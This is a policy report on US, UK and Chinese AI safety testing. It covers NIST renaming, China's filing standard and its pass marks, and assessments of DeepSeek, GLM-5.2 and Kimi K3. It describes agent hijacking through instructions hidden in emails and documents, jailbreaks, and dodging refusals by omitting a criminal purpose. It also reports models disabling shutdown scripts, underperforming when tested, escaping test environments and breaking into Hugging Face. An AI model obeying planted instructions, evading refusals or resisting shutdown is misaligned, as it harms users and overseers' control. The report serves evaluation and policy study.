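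The federal renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" mostly makes documents harder to find. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to adopt the term, and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST updated its main AI page the next day. The page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI RMF under its old name. The laboratory's AI programme is now the "SI Program", though NIST still gives the framework team's old name and email address. NIST has also changed its document numbering, so its January draft on benchmarks is AI 800-2 but its November draft on uplift is SP 2400-801. A customer who sees "SI" in a supplier's safety file may think it refers to machines far more intelligent than people, even when the product is an ordinary tool for reading leases.

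Delays in guidance do more harm, because in the meantime a small firm has to write more of its own rules, with less expertise than the people who were supposed to advise it. The Profile was not written for agents that act on a customer's behalf. In March 2026 CAISI listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming, after receiving about 400 submissions on the subject, but they do not appear in NIST's list of AI news up to early December. NIST's draft on attacks covers some of the same topics.

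Firms also have less help in choosing a model to build on. They have probably lost little information about American models, since CAISI was testing those confidentially. But they had come to rely on its public reports on Chinese models, which appeal to small firms because they are cheap and can run on a firm's own computers. If the July assessments are the last, a firm considering next year's Chinese models will need another source of information.

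In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 that came within days of its release. CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before Anthropic took it offline, but it was under orders not to publish. Foreign firms that had started building on Fable therefore could not use the government's findings to judge whether the restriction was likely to last. Access later reopened.

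### What survives a change of government

Published documents survive political changes best because anyone can save a copy, and a new president cannot change a version that customers have already written into their contracts. Laws that refer to the latest version, as Texas's does, are more exposed to federal revisions.

Open code also remains usable under any administration. In January 2025, the month of the handover, the institute described its first experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and released its improved testing code. Firms can still run that code, but it will go out of date, as Inspect's would if nobody maintained it.

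Industry standards may offer the strongest protection against political change, because no single government controls the bodies that write them. NIST has been preparing two "zero drafts", early texts that it plans to submit to those bodies. One covers testing, and the other covers how developers document their data and models. If an international body adopted either text, a later White House could not remove a paragraph from the standard. As of March 2026, NIST had released only outlines. Standards bodies also tend to be slow, and some charge for their documents, while the AI RMF is free.

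Unfinished guidance is much easier to drop than finished guidance. AI 800-1, the guidance on deliberate misuse, was in its second draft when Trump took office and is still a draft. A small lab can still use it but can't tell whether NIST stands by the advice.

CAISI's staff have stayed longer than its directors. Paul Christiano, who joined under Biden and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July 2026. Transformer reported that the centre was thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, although the AP mentions departures since then. Published documents can be reused after their authors leave, but evaluating a new model requires people to run the tests and interpret the results.

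### Secrecy, independence and money

The administration's case for secrecy has some merit. Officials worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A full record of how a model broke into a network, including the prompts that worked, could help the next attacker. That is a good reason to withhold methods and some details, but a weaker one to withhold overall scores. AISI publishes how far models get through its simulated attacks, and CAISI itself published results on Chinese models in July.

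The administration's other reason is that it wants less regulation. Executive Order 14409 opens by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. This goal supports the order's ban on compulsory licensing, but a published test result does not oblige a company to do anything. Officials could reply that voluntary measures tend to become requirements, as the AI RMF did in Texas. Even so, using a published result may be cheaper for a small firm than running the test itself.

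Two former officials told the AP anonymously that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The AP gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice one when results stay private.

Others told the AP that closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI's recent experience makes their argument reasonable. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's restricted models could do, yet according to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict them. Advisers close to the president had more influence. Britain's AISI also shows that an institute can be close to government leaders and still publish, since its chief technology officer,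 Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

However, small firms might gain little from a more influential CAISI, and could even find it less useful than before. Private advice to the White House could improve decisions about the most capable models, but a firm choosing a model or designing a test needs published material.

A small budget limits what CAISI can do for either group. The AP puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts half of a $10 million federal loan to CAISI spread over two years. A bill before Congress in July, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make it harder for a president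 to sideline CAISI, but Congress could still underfund it.

### How AISI compares

The UK's institute, AISI, has also changed its name, and it got an interim director in September 2025. But its mandate still focuses on testing advanced AI, and its funding looks more secure because the British government promised it more money in October 2026. AISI has also kept publishing. The safety documents for the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

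Even with its larger budget, AISI cut funding for the maintainers of Inspect Evals in 2025, and a future British government could also change course. For now, an American firm can use Inspect and read AISI's reports without asking permission, which gives it some protection against changes in Washington. It would still need NIST to keep the AI RMF up to date, because American customers and state laws refer to that framework and AISI cannot change it.

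## China's standards and testing bodies as a route to Chinese developers

American firms can ignore NIST's framework, but a Chinese company must file its model with the government before it opens a chatbot to the public. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing newly filed services. No voluntary programme in Britain, Singapore or the US has evidence of reaching so many developers. But the filing mostly tests whether a model produces content that the state forbids or considers harmful. Chinese bodies also test whether models could help someone break into a network or make a weapon, but developers are largely free to ignore those tests.

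### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing system under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. The duty to file covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this broadly, so it covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public. Foreign companies must file too. Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in November, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

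A company that offers its own model has to complete a national filing through its provincial office. A developer whose application directly calls a model someone else has filed only has to register the application with the local office, and 955 applications had been registered this way by the end of October. A start-up that builds a travel assistant on Alibaba's filed model therefore doesn't have to repeat the work Alibaba did for its filing. The start-up's product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

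Registration covers direct use of a filed model, so a firm that changes the weights by fine-tuning probably needs its own filing. Many companies must also make a separate "algorithm filing" with the CAC's central office, a requirement that applies to generative products (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

### From self-assessment to filing number

The tests come from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it released a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated into English. The government later turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies are formally free to ignore it. But one of its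 stated purposes is to support filing, so an applicant has little real choice but to follow it.

The company first writes its test questions and compiles a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. It then tests its own model or hires an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, the assessor gives each provision one of three results: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the company did the work itself, three people in positions of responsibility must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the person in charge of the legal part. In a small firm, one person may sign in two capacities.

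The company submits the report to the provincial office, with supporting material such as its test questions and keyword list. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the application goes to the CAC in Beijing. The company can launch once the CAC accepts the filing and issues a number.

A failed item does not automatically end an application. The company can argue that a different measure it has used works equally well, or describe what it has tried and how it will meet the requirement later. The report's overall conclusion is then that the model partially meets the requirements. Officials decide what to do next, and they don't always explain their decisions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without learning exactly why, and had to ask other companies what to change. It passed the second time, after months.

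Beijing's internet office offers companies one-to-one guidance and has since cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Small firms probably benefit most, because they have no compliance staff with filing experience.

### The pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of GB/T 45654, keeps the pass marks of the 2024 document.

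| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Safe answers, judged by software | Same bank | At least 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

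The 2024 version required two separate software checks, one using keywords and one using a classification model, and the 2025 version combines them. Both versions also cover training data. People inspect at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and software screens at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be acceptable.

An answer is safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The test applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer cannot pass by adding a word filter to an unsafe model. Singapore's Starter Kit, by contrast, tests the whole application first.

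Suppose a company of 30 people has trained a model that helps teenagers with history homework. Its staff read 1,000 answers and find 914 acceptable (91.4%), and its software accepts 922 of another 1,000 (92.2%). The model also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it fails because it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), and the limit is 15 (5%). Most of the 21 are harmless questions about wars and ethnic minorities.

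The engineers retrain the model to be less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions (4%), but it refuses 282 of the questions it should refuse (94%), three short of the 285 it needs. A third version correctly refuses 286 questions and wrongly refuses 14, so it passes both tests.

A company could also pass by luck. A model that would refuse 94% of all such questions has about a 28% chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. The company can keep drawing new samples, and the pass marks don't adjust for chance.

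The company also writes its own questions, so it can make them easy. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the same questions appear in the final assessment, the score will partly reflect practice on those questions. The officials' questions offer some protection against this, but the CAC does not publish them or the scores.

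All the risks count equally, so a model could fail every question on the promotion of terrorism and still pass both tests, unless an official happened to ask about it. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on that risk, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. The refusal test needs only 20 such questions in its bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that failed all 12 could still have a refusal rate of 96%.

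Writing 3,000 questions at three minutes each would take about 150 hours. Reading 1,600 answers and 4,000 items of training data might take another 60 hours. A company of 30 could do this work once, but it should also update the questions every month and the keywords every week. It should also reassess the model after every important upgrade, a duty that NIST only recommends to American firms.

### What the 31 risks cover

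| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health |
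| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Seriously inaccurate or useless medical or financial answers |

The first category contains most of the political controls, though it also covers terrorism and violence, which most governments restrict. Much of the rest resembles what Singapore or NIST would advise a company to check.

A model cannot pass by avoiding all political questions, because those it should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer has to train the model to answer these without producing forbidden content, which is harder than training it to change the subject. A specialised model can skip topics irrelevant to its purpose, but the developer must then add questions on those topics to the list it refuses.

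None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. An assessor might treat a request for malware as content prohibited by law, but the test would only show whether the model refused, not how much it could help an attacker who got past the refusal. AISI uses simulated networks to measure the latter.

The 2024 document did address these dangers in one sentence, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological and chemical weapons. The document included no test for these dangers, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the sentence. The 2025 standard does require developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which is a more technical security check.

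### The Safety Governance Framework

TC260 deals with severe risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. The levels depend on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. That version also warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, considered the warning a significant development but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

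TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a present problem. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested, or escaped a test environment into real outside systems. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit. The framework adds material on agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

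The framework gives separate guidance to people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them, so an application developer has less to search through than in NIST's profile. It is not law, but in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. Wen also expects companies that follow it to earn their users' trust.

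Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has become cautious about binding AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The national Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that it creates no new obligations for developers. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes much of the English-language reporting on Chinese AI safety.

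### CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the association

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, offers companies voluntary tests. The AI Safety Benchmark it launched in April 2024 covered an unusually wide range of topics, including whether a model showed an appetite for power or hostility to humanity. But the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, as Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Even so, of three Chinese safety benchmarks Ding checked, it was the only one with regular updates.

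CAICT widened it again in February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, version 2.0 is the most comprehensive overhaul so far and adds frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models. Companies can register for CAICT's assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers this year's first round. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had also begun building a state-led benchmark covering data leaks and hallucinations.

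Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. TC260's newest framework treats this risk as more urgent.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone furthest in testing for severe risks. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer should not cross. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. Above the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

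The laboratory applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Those results are from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models Chinese companies sell now. But the method is public, and a small lab could use it.

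China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to Western safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its Chinese name means a research network (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It mainly represents Chinese views on AI safety abroad. There is no public sign that it tests models for developers, and it is not part of the Network.

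| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Covers cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and registration | Compulsory for most public services | No specific test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but the filing relies on it | No specific test |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
| CAICT's benchmark and assessments | Voluntary | Since February 2026 |
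| Company safety commitments | Voluntary | In general terms |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests | Research | Yes |

### What developers do beyond the filing

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data, be more open about their systems and research frontier risks. Nobody appears to check whether they keep these promises.

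Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also made the Seoul promise to publish a safety policy, but none of the policies METR counted came from a Chinese company. Some developers publish test results without a policy. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests and described how attackers could get past the model's refusals.

There are signs of more substantial work in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an index of its newsletter, lists a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's efforts to curb the use of its Kimi model in cyberattacks. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

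Moonshot's decision is useful evidence because the company gave up some capability even though the filing standard did not require it to. But TC260 or CAICT may not have persuaded the company, since Moonshot also sells to foreign customers and may have worried about export restrictions or bad publicity abroad.

Most labs seem to do less. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, concludes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority. Several of the people it spoke to partly blamed American chip restrictions, which leave labs with less computing power for tests. That explanation is plausible for large tests of agents, but not for the filing's question banks, which need very little computing power.

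### Open weights and internal use

The filing covers services to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A lab can therefore train its strongest model and let its own engineers use it for months without filing anything. Many of the incidents that worry TC260, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, would happen during that period.

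Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a public service either. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release advanced models for anyone to download, and considers those models a serious threat to American security. Chinese officials allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not find the risk unacceptable. Open models have also attracted foreign users to Chinese technology and earned China some goodwill abroad. China introduced export controls on AI this autumn, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open releases.

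Many open models also run in their makers' own chatbots, which do require a filing. Since the standard tests the model's original output, the developer has to train acceptable political answers into the weights, where they remain when users abroad download the model. CAISI has found official Chinese narratives in the answers of downloaded DeepSeek models.

The regulator can still oversee a Chinese firm that builds a public service on an open model, because the 2024 document requires the firm to choose a foundation model that the developer has already filed. This oversight does not extend to criminals who download the same weights, since they will not file anything.

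### How far compulsion has worked

Companies completed 446 generative AI filings in China in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, they completed another 497, and registrations rose from 435 to 955. By comparison, Singapore's pilot and sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May.

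The law explains most of this uptake. To show an effect, the CAC would have to publish models' first-attempt scores and what companies changed before they passed, but it does not even publish how many models fail. The history-homework company would certainly have changed its model, but real companies that went through this process have mostly said little about it. According to CSET's translation note on the 2025 standard, it is also unclear how far the stricter requirements can be enforced, given fierce competition and the pace at which Chinese companies release new models.

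Enforcement figures show that many products escape the system or break its rules after launch. In the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The number of non-compliant products is more than six times the number on the two registers combined. Some may be trivial apps, and the total does not show how many had failed to file.

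The best independent Chinese evidence on severe risks comes from Concordia AI, whose platform tests frontier models every few months. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Companies had to meet the filing standard throughout that period, but the standard does not test for either problem.

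Chinese officials say they take these dangers seriously. President Xi said during a visit to Washington in September that AI must stay under human control (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But China's foreign ministry dismissed proposals from American AI leaders for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Some prominent Chinese scientists are more worried. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

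The Asia Society found that regulators remain focused on controlling content. The filing system supports that view, since the only tests required of every filed model are content tests. TC260's framework, unlike the standard, shows that officials understand the other risks. But a small Chinese lab with limited time will put the tests it needs for a launch ahead of a framework it can ignore. Moonshot has the resources to do more, but the history-homework company would probably stop at the 31 risks.

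The West has almost the opposite problem, in that Inspect can test a model's hacking skills but no small Western developer has to run it. The Chinese standard gives Chinese developers no reason to use Inspect either. A Western government could copy the Chinese method without the political questions by requiring a short set of tests before launch and letting applications rely on the results of the model they are built on. The government would have to write the questions itself, because otherwise companies would again write their own tests.

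China could also add severe risks to the tests it already requires. It recently extended its rules to AI on phones and human-like companions, and the government says it is speeding up work on a general AI law. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposals for eight standards on agents, including one on security testing. If the filing relied on such a standard, every company that launched an agent for the public would have to run the tests. Small companies now have a list of 31 risks to work from and face a two-month queue. They would need much more help to test agents, which takes sandboxes and engineers as well as test questions.

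## US and UK government tests of Chinese open-weight models

China's compulsory tests do not measure whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon. The US and British governments have tested Chinese models for some of these abilities without a request from the developers. CAISI published four assessments between September 2025 and July 2026, and a fifth jointly with AISI. The assessments give small firms free information about models that many American companies already use. However, four of the five came out after anyone could download the model, too late to affect its release. Two Chinese labs have since become more careful about their models' hacking skills, but there is no direct evidence that the tests were the reason.

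### The five assessments

| Models | Published | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind US models in ability and much easier to hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release; strong censorship in Chinese, little in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models, but cheap for its ability |
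| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Probably the best open model at its release; mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but far behind the best US models |

The first study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

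In the second study, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of official Chinese talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. A firm that checked the model only in English could miss a problem that its Chinese-speaking customers would notice.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, partly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

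### How the capability scale works

CAISI combines many benchmark scores into one number with item response theory, a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the two. On the scale in CAISI's charts, the odds that a model of ability *A* succeeds at a task of difficulty *D* are 10 to the power (*A* − *D*)/400.

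An extra 400 points therefore multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, or a chance of about 71%, and another 400 points would raise the chance to about 96%.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 78% chance. To express a gap in months, CAISI looks for an American model with a similar score and checks its release date.

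A single number doesn't show how models compare on different skills. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 46% to Opus's 63% on a test of abstract reasoning. A company that wants a model for one kind of work should look at the separate scores.

### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's servers

The most complete of the 2026 assessments is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests; without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

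Because CAISI ran the weights privately, Z.ai could not see the questions or treat CAISI differently from other users. But CAISI also tested the model without any filters that Z.ai or another hosting company might add, so the safeguard results apply best to firms that run the model themselves. CAISI warns that hosted versions may behave differently.

CAISI tested hacking ability with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for each. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 milestones range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the share of all available milestones reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

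Those figures understate how useful GLM-5.2 is to a criminal. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off, using versions the public cannot normally get. A criminal would have to choose between GLM-5.2 with no outer safeguards and a stronger American model that may block the request.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI put the model in charge of a simulated workspace and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. For each model, CAISI used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in practice runs, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task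 and one way of delivering it.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, each of which could run to 300 messages. This is probably because the requests sounded criminal while the tasks looked like ordinary security research, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the criminal purpose.

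Refusing all such work would also have drawbacks. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, during a test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after the safeguards on American models hindered the work. A small security firm may prefer GLM-5.2 for the same reason.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

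CAISI's report gave firms considering GLM-5.2 results on hacking, hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai, the model's developer, had published none of its own.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In a July study, the AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro to estimate how long defenders have before open models catch up with the best closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

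AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI's estimate is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro, since CAISI tested mathematics, science and reasoning as well as hacking.

Once an open model has a skill, it is also much cheaper to use than a closed one. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

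AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By August, Z.ai's next model had nearly matched it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests. That is above CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 and just below its figure for Mythos Preview. The set-ups may have differed somewhat, but the scores suggest the gap was still only about four months.

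### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its apps and its paid service for programmers, and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes explain that they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

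| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws where the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's 32% is the share of milestones it reached, not the share of targets it broke into, and it never reached the most serious milestone. GLM-5.2's score is slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report, which suggests that small differences between these scores mean little.

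K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Their simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

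They also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length before they had done all they could. UK AISI's *Blog* describes earlier research in which raising such caps changed how capable models appeared. K3's average of 17 steps may therefore understate how far it would get for an attacker who could pay for more tokens.

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes the American models as unnamed. This further weakens the comparison, because readers cannot repeat it or tell which models make up the 76% average.

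K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on these. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's models, as a White House adviser had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the output would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot could also have concentrated on the office work and programming that its customers pay for.

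### What a test can change after release

CAISI's web page says it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone presumably updated that figure before release. The nine-day wait may have been related to the reported order in June to pause such publications.

By then the weights had been public for a month. Z.ai could have added filters to its own service, but it could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. Users can remove those refusals, which makes the model more dangerous, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse.

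The K3 assessment came four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, so Moonshot still had time to withhold them. The institutes' results gave it little reason to do so, because K3 was far weaker than closed models already on sale. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the release went ahead. A more alarming result would have better tested whether four days' notice is enough.

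Customers can still use a late assessment to choose a different model, and network defenders can use it to estimate how soon cheap attacks will arrive. The developer can also apply the findings to its next model. The delay matters less for that purpose because Z.ai and Moonshot each released a successor within about three months.

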